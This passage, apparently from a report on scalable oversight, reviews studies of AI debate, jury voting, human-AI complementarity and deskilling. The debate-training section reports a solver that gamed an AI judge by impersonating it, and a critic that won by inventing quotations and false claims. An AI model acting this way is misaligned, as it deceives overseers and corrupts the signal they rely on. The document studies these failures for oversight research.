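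Both studies used members of the public who spent a short time on one case. Neither tested the selected and trained superjudges that Irving and Askell had in mind, who might do considerably better. The studies do suggest that a company that switched to debate with its existing raters would get a weak signal that skilled rhetoric could distort.

### Debate as a training method

Training gives debaters many chances to learn what persuades a judge. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such training with an AI judge. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether each final answer was right without seeing the official answer. The researchers used the official answers only for measurement.

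In the ordinary version, the solver's reward was the judge's approval. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each problem. The solver's reward was the share of votes it received, and the critic's was the remaining share, apart from penalties for breaking the rules on length and format.

Without a critic, the judge's approval rose while accuracy eventually fell. The solver learned to add commentary to its answers in which it impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included this. Over the run, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. This is the kind of judge hacking Zhou observed. Kenton and colleagues explain in a summary that it happens because winning over an AI judge is often easier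 than solving the problem.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts went on tracking the truth for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic. Training directly on the official answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the accuracy lost by relying on the weaker judge. The gain of two points matters less than the fact that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Where nobody has the official answers, developers cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they need a method that does not depend on stopping at the right moment.

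The critic also exploited the judge. In preliminary runs its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, including the ones the solver had got right. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques above a word limit, and limits of up to 150 words worked. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Length also had the largest estimated effect of any technique on Liu and colleagues' human judges, though that estimate was uncertain.

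Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its reply to 50 words. The critic began inventing quotations from the solver and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level the normal judge reached with a single critique. An extra round had not helped the normal judge, so additional argument seems to help most when the judge is least able to work out the answer itself.

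Another test suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the judge. The researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The same model had learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but it was slow to learn how to persuade the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. The equivalent with a human reviewer would be an AI that finds a real flaw in a safety case but cannot convince the reviewer of it.

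All of this took place in mathematics, where every problem has a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find persuasive falsehoods much harder to recognise in questions about values or open-ended research.

### Why AI judges give conflicting results

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives the clearest explanation of why some AI judges benefit from debate and others do not. It paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its own answer. In debate, a second copy of that model read the answer and said whether it agreed, so neither copy had to defend a position it thought false.

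The table shows how much the judge's score improved under debate compared with consultancy. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers. The last column is the share of sampled correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem for itself.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, then debate |
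|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7 to 14 points, depending on instructions | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 16 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | None detectable | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | None detectable | 67%, 53% |

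Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's remarks as claims to check. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's remarks. Zhou tries to correct the same habit by making a judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one.

Where debate worked, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected right answers about as often as before. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals changed very few verdicts. On the programming problems, adding a second advocate for the proposed answer did not produce the same gain, which suggests that the benefit came from independent criticism rather than extra computing. This explanation is still a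 hypothesis, because there were only five pairings and the successes were concentrated among the more capable models.

It does fit the results for AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues, which also used human judges. Most of the commercial models already had the relevant knowledge, scoring between 85% and 93% before reading anything, so debate could add little. Debate raised GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this fall was not quite statistically significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, perhaps because it could not assess the arguments well enough to reject the false ones.

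When Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to start with either a true or a false general belief, the results were equally uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed, but its accuracy when starting from the false belief fell from 13% to 8%. Telling a model to hold a belief only imperfectly imitates a person who holds one, since the model may treat the belief as role-play.

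In 2024 Kenton and colleagues found that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues therefore suspect that debate is useful when the gap in ability is moderate, so that the judge has something to learn from the debaters and is able to learn it. People did benefit in their study, even though the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest. Nobody has yet varied the gap systematically with human judges, so the studies cannot show how strong an AI would have to be before debate stopped helping people.

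Results from experiments that train debaters differ for further reasons. Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues, who also used mathematics and a weaker judge but saw judge hacking get worse as accuracy rose. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems, so they limited its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, larger models and the word limit. Any of these might explain the difference, so researchers cannot yet rely on debate training to protect a judge without trial and error in each new setting.

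### Judge hacking in recursive debates

In a debate like the ledger game, one mistaken judgement decides the whole case. A judge who assesses 99% of the thousand payments correctly would still get about ten wrong. A dishonest debater who knows which ten can put the false step in one of them and win every time.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call for solutions to this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that juries with varied members could reduce the danger. In Voudouris and colleagues' view, a jury must withstand the worst claims a hostile debater could steer it towards, a much stricter standard than doing well on average. They leave open how to use jurors' confidence, how varied a jury should be, whether jurors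 should talk to each other, and whether to mix people with AI.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list several weaknesses in human supervision: biased judgement, disagreement about values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would otherwise have happened, and the inability to verify work that needs expertise. Debate is aimed mainly at the last of these. A jury is meant to deal with bias without improving each juror's ability.

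### Seven votes

The hope behind juries comes from an eighteenth-century result, Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of seven judges is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least four are right is

35p⁴(1 − p)³ + 21p⁵(1 − p)² + 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷.

For p = 57.6%, the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' judges after a debate, the four terms are 29.4%, 23.9%, 10.8% and 2.1%, which add up to about 66%. For p = 45%, they add up to about 39%.

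| Independent judges | Majority right if each is right 57.6% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 45% |
| 3 | 61% | 43% |
| 7 | 66% | 39% |
| 101 | About 94% | About 16% |

A jury therefore helps only on questions where its members are right more often than not. Liu and colleagues' judges were right 41% of the time when the truthful side spoke second. A majority vote of seven independent judges with that accuracy would be right only about 31% of the time.

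The calculation for p = 57.6% also assumes that the judges do not share their mistakes. Suppose instead that each judge is right 80% of the time on six-tenths of the questions, where nothing misleads them, and 24% of the time on the rest, where most people hold the same misconception. Their average is still

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 24% = 57.6%.

A jury of seven would now be right about 97% of the time on the straightforward questions and 6% of the time on the misleading ones, or 60.5% overall. Thousands of jurors would do no better than 60%. A single judge would be right 24% of the time on the misleading questions, so a dishonest debater who could steer the debate towards them would be more likely to win before the jury.

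*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra votes. If K judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the formula implies that they are worth about

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ at 0.3, seven judges count for 2.5. In the study itself, the best panel of three judged 89.61% of answers correctly and the best single judge 89.55%. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) states a similar loss, which the formula would produce at a correlation of about 0.44. Its best single AI judge beat the panel, because the others added votes but little new information. Earlier work had favoured panels partly because it compared them with the average judge.

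Carro and colleagues tested the idea by combining the answers their human judges had already given. Simple majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure in the study for human judges. Most of that improvement came from the debates. Individual judges in the same pool had reached 61.3%, so simple voting added about one point and weighting about four.

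Discussion did not help. Groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% after the debate to 62.2% after the discussion. The accuracy of people who discussed the question with two AI models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Discussion can make AI juries less accurate. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority gave in 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. Even when no consensus was required, outnumbered copies abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, although they had been more confident in the correct ones. They were mostly following the majority, and any tendency for lies to be harder to defend than to refute did little to protect correct answers.

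Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues cannot say whether the models made the difference, because they had also given these judges different personal backgrounds. They did not test voting among varied judges. Increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven did not reliably improve results in any arrangement they compared.

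For a safety case, these results favour using a few reviewers with different training who record their verdicts before they confer. A company could check how often the reviewers make the same mistakes by testing them on old cases with known outcomes. But *SLMJury* points out that choosing the judges whose errors overlap least requires knowing which questions each will get wrong, and nobody has that information for a new system.

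## Whether an AI assistant makes an overseer more accurate

Many overseers who use AI work with a single assistant that offers an answer, an explanation or some evidence, and then decide for themselves. Researchers judge such help by two standards. The easier one to meet is that people do better with the assistant than without it. The harder one is complementarity, in which the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. If a pair falls short of complementarity, the better of the two would have been more accurate alone. A company may still want a person involved as protection because it cannot be sure that the AI shares its aims, but it then has to accept less accurate decisions.

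### 106 experiments and their successors

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

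The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, working with it improved on their solo performance by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One team ran the same experiment on different tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. That is discouraging for the oversight of systems more capable than their overseers.

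The kind of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people had to choose among fixed options, as a safety reviewer does when accepting or rejecting a safety case. They gained 0.19 when people created open-ended work such as text or images. That gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is probably real. In creative work, people can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether this works better.

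Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, which includes chatbots (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results could be compared with the AI working alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone. The new studies overlap very little with the old ones, so the pattern also holds for newer technology. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work, but this is a correlation across very different experiments.

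*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the 2024 data and finds that people and AI performed better together in experiments that both told people whether their answers had been right and explained the AI's advice. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* describes the earlier conclusion as too pessimistic. Overseers can get such feedback only on cases where the right answer is known, so, as with superjudges, the skill would have to carry over to cases where it isn't.

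### A hundred claims

Complementarity can arise when a human is more accurate than an AI on the cases where the AI is unsure. Suppose a safety reviewer and an AI each judge 100 claims in a safety case. The AI reports high confidence on 80 claims and gets 72 of them right. It reports low confidence on the other 20 and gets 10 right, for a total of 82. The reviewer gets only 75 of the 100 right, but that includes 15 of the 20 low-confidence claims. If the company accepts the AI's judgement on the 80 claims and the reviewer's on the 20, it gets 72 + 15 = 87 right.

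In general,

gain over the AI alone = s × (h − a),

where s is the share of cases that go to the person, and h and a are the accuracy of the person and the AI on those cases. Here the gain is 0.2 × (75% − 50%), or 5 percentage points. The reviewer's score on all 100 claims is 75 in every row of the table below, yet the gain ranges from 5 points to less than nothing.

| Situation | AI right on its 20 low-confidence claims | Reviewer right on the same 20 | AI alone | Together |
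|---|---|---|---|---|
| They err on different claims | 10 | 15 | 82 | 87 |
| Their errors coincide | 10 | 10 | 82 | 82 |
| The AI has almost caught up | 14 | 15 | 86 | 87 |
| The AI has overtaken the reviewer | 16 | 15 | 88 | 87 |

A reviewer's average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much the reviewer adds. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly compared how accurate people and AI are, and have paid less attention to how their errors are distributed. Overlap between what the person and the AI know can also mislead the person. According to an MIT study described in WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, an assistant does not improve people's accuracy, and can reduce it, if they don't realise it is telling them something they already know. For example, a reviewer who has read the same flawed test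 report as the AI may mistake the AI's agreement for independent support.

The arrangement also depends on finding the AI's errors. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 750 audits of medical records, where a typical question was whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Two systems with almost the same accuracy can require different amounts of human work, depending on how well a company can identify the cases each gets wrong.

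### Checking Gemini's facts

Google DeepMind tried this division of labour on a real oversight task, judging whether sentences written by its Gemini models were accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers the models had given to users, and scored the judgements against labels from high-quality raters. In the first round, 475 people recruited online checked the sentences by searching the web. The researchers also ran an AI fact-checker, which searched the web too, 50 times on each sentence. They took its most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

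The AI's verdict stood if its confidence was above 0.62. Otherwise, the majority verdict of several people replaced it.

| Who decides | Sentences judged correctly |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI, or a majority of people where its confidence is low | 89.3% |
| The same, when people also see evidence the AI has found | 91.3% |

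Under the rule, people judged 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On these the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The formula above gives a gain of 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, which matches the result. On the other sentences the AI was right about 92% of the time and the human majority about 82%, so relying on people there would have lowered accuracy. When people judged every sentence with the AI's help, they were more accurate than unaided people but no more accurate than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so 1.6 points may be slightly too high, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI.

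### Showing the evidence and hiding the verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of helping raters with the low-confidence sentences, each on a separate group. Some groups saw only the search results and web page quotations the AI had found. Others also saw some combination of its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. Only the search results and quotations together detectably raised overall accuracy.

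The reason was over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw its reasoning and verdict were correct 84% to 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did worse than people without help, and the losses roughly cancelled the gains. People who saw only the evidence scored 79.3% when the AI was right, a smaller improvement. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, against 61.5% without help. Quotations from real web pages can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Another group saw the case for each verdict side by side, as in a one-round debate. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they didn't benefit from it either, possibly because they had so much text to read.

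The last step in the table, from 89.3% to 91.3%, is less certain than the others. The evidence round was open to people from earlier rounds, so some raters had already practised. In a later round, individual raters working without help reached 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and combining their majority verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3%. Showing these practised raters the evidence no longer made a detectable difference to their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. Some of the assistant's apparent benefit may therefore have come from practice. For a company with a stable team of reviewers, training could be as useful as the tool, and a tool that helps new staff may make experienced staff less accurate.

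### Confirmation bias

In the fact-checking experiment, people could often find the truth with a search engine. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with questions on subjects that most people cannot easily check: medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. The AI was right on 75% of them, so someone who always agreed with it would have scored 75%. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

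In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, reliably below the AI's 75%. On average, people multiplied the odds they gave to the AI's original answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not well enough for their judgement to improve on the AI's answers alone.

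Half of these people had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the AI's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the study did not establish that the arguments improved it. The researchers also read the 72 conversations after which people chose correctly even though the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught the AI in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Catching contradictions would work poorly against an AI that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

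The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer written by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions from the AI to guide their research. This group scored 73% and the other group 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The guidance may even have done slight harm. Between their first and last estimates, the odds people gave the correct answer rose by a factor of about 3.2 without the guidance and about 2.7 with it. Experts thought only about 40% of the AI's suggested questions would have helped.

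Doing research also made people more confident in the AI's answer when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe. People may have found support for some of the AI's minor claims and taken it as support for its conclusion. A safety reviewer could easily make the same mistake after checking ten correct figures in a case that goes wrong at the eleventh step.

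Ten other people did the same research without any AI and averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more than those of the 106 people who had read the AI's answers, and two of the ten, who scored 90% and 88%, beat all 106. Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result fits the idea that the AI's answers pulled everyone towards the AI's accuracy, including people who could have done better.

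These findings conflict with a well-known earlier experiment. Bowman and colleagues reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people talking to a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that experiment's data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answer on the rest, a strategy that works only as long as people know things the AI does not.

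### Advice and conversation

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports a more favourable result, using data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. Working with GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 points. Working with Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39% alone, still raised accuracy by about 16 points. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself.

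Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to 1,621 people who had received written advice from an AI and could not reply to it. On every question where the advice was wrong, these people did worse than people working alone. They got 21% to 38% of the gain available to someone who always knew whether to trust the AI. Conversing with an AI may therefore protect people from its mistakes, perhaps because they have to explain the problem and can question the answer.

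The two sets of data also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, any of which could explain the contrast. Conversation did not produce complementarity in Recchia and colleagues' first study, where people knew very little about the subject at the start. Conversation may help mainly when people know enough to ask good questions.

Some people were consistently better at working with AI, and they were not always the ones who did best alone. Those who were better at inferring what knowledge the AI had gained more from using it, but were no better at solving problems alone. A company choosing reviewers to work with an assistant should therefore test them both with and without it. The systems in this study were weak by the standards of late 2026, and people would have less to add to an assistant that was right far more often.

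### Forecasting with an assistant

Forecasting tests assistance on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In the main controlled experiment, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people for six forecasts in November 2023, including how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Some could consult a version of GPT-4 instructed to reason like the best human forecasters. A control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to make forecasts. The GPT-4 assistant reduced the average error by 24% compared with the control group.

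A third group used the same GPT-4 model, but it was instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. This group's error was 28% lower than the control group's. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance, and its size depended on one unusual question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, but the researchers ran this comparison only after seeing the data.

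Surprisingly, even a deliberately bad adviser helped. When the researchers asked it directly, it overestimated the number of arrivals by 471%, so people can't simply have copied its forecasts. They may have ignored its more extreme numbers and still benefited from discussing the question with it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the experiment did not isolate the cause. The experiment also had no group without AI and did not test whether people with AI did better than the AI alone, so it cannot show complementarity.

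*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) did make that comparison, in a pilot study of 78 people who forecast the outcomes of questions on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The study scored them by the average squared error of their probabilities, multiplied by 100, so lower scores are better and answering 50% every time scores 25.

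| Forecasters | Number of people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| Four AI models alone | – | 5.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, slightly better than people without it and much worse than the AI models. This matches the meta-analyses, but results varied widely among the people with AI. Those who used it to check an existing guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time, which would fit confirmation bias. The nine best users scored better than any of the four models, although their lead over the models' average was not quite statistically significant. Ming sorted people into these groups after watching how they worked, so the study cannot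 show that teaching others to work like the best users would improve their forecasts.

People also need to be increasingly skilled to add useful input to an AI's judgement. Professional forecasters and the best AI forecasting systems were statistically tied in a summer 2026 contest (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Most overseers are not professional forecasters. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested predictions about new business ventures and found that combining the best human's predictions with the best AI model's was no more accurate than using the model's alone. The study combined the predictions only after both had finished, so it did not test whether working together would have made them more accurate.

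## Whether people keep the gain when the AI is removed

Most experiments on AI assistance measure people's accuracy while they can still use the assistant. An overseer also needs to judge well without it, because a company that suspects a fault in a safety reviewer's assistant might switch it off. Even while the assistant is running, a reviewer who can judge a safety case only with its help has no independent way to tell when that help is wrong. A second AI could check the first, but the two might make the same mistakes.

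Experienced reviewers risk deskilling, a loss of unassisted ability caused by using AI. New reviewers may never acquire that ability. Most of the controlled experiments are about learning, and the best-known field study is about experts.

### The skilling effect

To find out whether using an AI changes people's own ability, researchers have to compare its users with people who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the skilling effect at a given decision as

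skilling effect = unassisted result after AI help on every earlier decision − unassisted result after no AI help at all,

averaged over everyone in the trial. A negative value indicates deskilling, and a positive one means that people have become better at deciding alone. People can show a negative effect without getting any worse, because those who never had the AI have been practising in the meantime.

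Suppose a company tests safety reviewers on the fiftieth claim they judge.

| Help on the first 49 claims | Help on the fiftieth | Correct on the fiftieth |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 70% |
| None | AI | 80% |
| AI | AI | 77% |
| AI | None | 64% |

The assistant adds ten points when a reviewer first uses it. The gain falls to seven as reviewers get used to it, perhaps because they check its answers less carefully. Their unassisted accuracy falls from 70 to 64, a skilling effect of minus six points. A company that tracked only assisted accuracy would miss this loss.

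Few trials can detect whether using an algorithm has weakened people's own judgement. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials, and only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use an algorithm repeatedly. One common design gives the same people help on some decisions, chosen at random, and none on others. If the help has weakened their judgement, their unassisted decisions are worse than they would have been had they never received it, so the algorithm looks better than it is. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people help throughout, giving others none, and introducing or withdrawing it at staggered times for the rest.

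### Answers and hints

Ten to fifteen minutes of AI use can produce a negative skilling effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5, already supplied with the solutions, in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, then lost access without warning. The other group worked alone throughout. The table shows how both groups did on the last three problems in each experiment.

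| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI use, without AI | Skipped: after AI use, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, corrected design | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could reach three by copying the AI. The exclusions removed about 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so fewer weak participants remained in the group without AI. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. This removed similar shares of both groups, and the gap shrank to six points. The difference in skipping in this experiment could be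 due to chance.

People in the second experiment also reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by people who never had the AI. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't show that the type of use caused the difference. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but that test had only three easy problems. People who had the AI but said they ignored it solved 89%, well above the group without it. Ignoring the AI is unlikely to have improved their skill with fractions, so the groups probably differed in ability or motivation from the start.

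These experiments measured effort as well as skill, because participants earned the same however many problems they solved and could skip any problem without penalty. A professional reviewer has stronger reasons to persist. Liu and colleagues suggest that an AI that answers in seconds changes how long people think a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. The researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they don't know how long the effect lasts.

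### Programmers and puzzle solvers

Programmers who learn with an AI may not learn enough to check its code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. The group with the assistant was not reliably faster, and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards without AI, compared with 67% for the other group. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is much of what a person supervising an AI programmer has to do. Some people used the assistant and still learned well, mostly by asking about concepts or requesting explanations along with the code. But they chose to work that way, so the approach itself may not be why they learned more. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) concludes that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

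Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to influence how much people relied on the AI by charging for it. They gave 124 people puzzles that required putting six objects in the right order. People first worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to an AI, then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed the correct position of one object and cost a small part of the person's bonus. One group paid nearly twice as much per request as the other.

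Between the first and last stages, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose in all three groups, by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. The evidence for a difference between the group without AI and the group with cheap help is weak, since it passed only a lenient statistical test. Accuracy at the end was about the same in every group, but people who had had cheap help took longer, averaging 112 seconds per puzzle against 92 for those without AI. If anything, they had learned more slowly, but they had not lost a skill.

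How often people asked for help did not predict how much they improved. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking improved more, although the researchers had not assigned anyone to do so. People also did better with the AI than without it, so a company cannot infer a reviewer's own ability from their assisted work.

The same problem appears on a larger scale in competitive programming. Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao had to infer AI use from signs such as fewer attempts per solved problem. Two programmers can submit equally good AI-assisted work even if one has used AI to practise more effectively and the other to avoid practising. The records are consistent with the idea that AI-free qualifying tests admit the first programmer and exclude the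 second.

### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

The main evidence that experts can lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 of these examinations. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Before then, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

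With the AI switched on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. A trial that compared only days with the AI and days without it would have shown a gain of about three percentage points. But on both kinds of day the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before the AI was introduced, although the drop on AI days could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI.

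All 19 doctors had used the AI by the end, so the study cannot separate the AI's effect from other changes over the same months. The largest was in workload, which rose from 795 examinations to 1,382 after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods, though the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, as would happen if those high rates had been partly luck.

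Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) describe another objection in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. The average number of adenomas found per examination did not fall by a statistically reliable amount, and the number of advanced adenomas, which matter most, hardly changed. Critics find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

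A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
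|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier examinations | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

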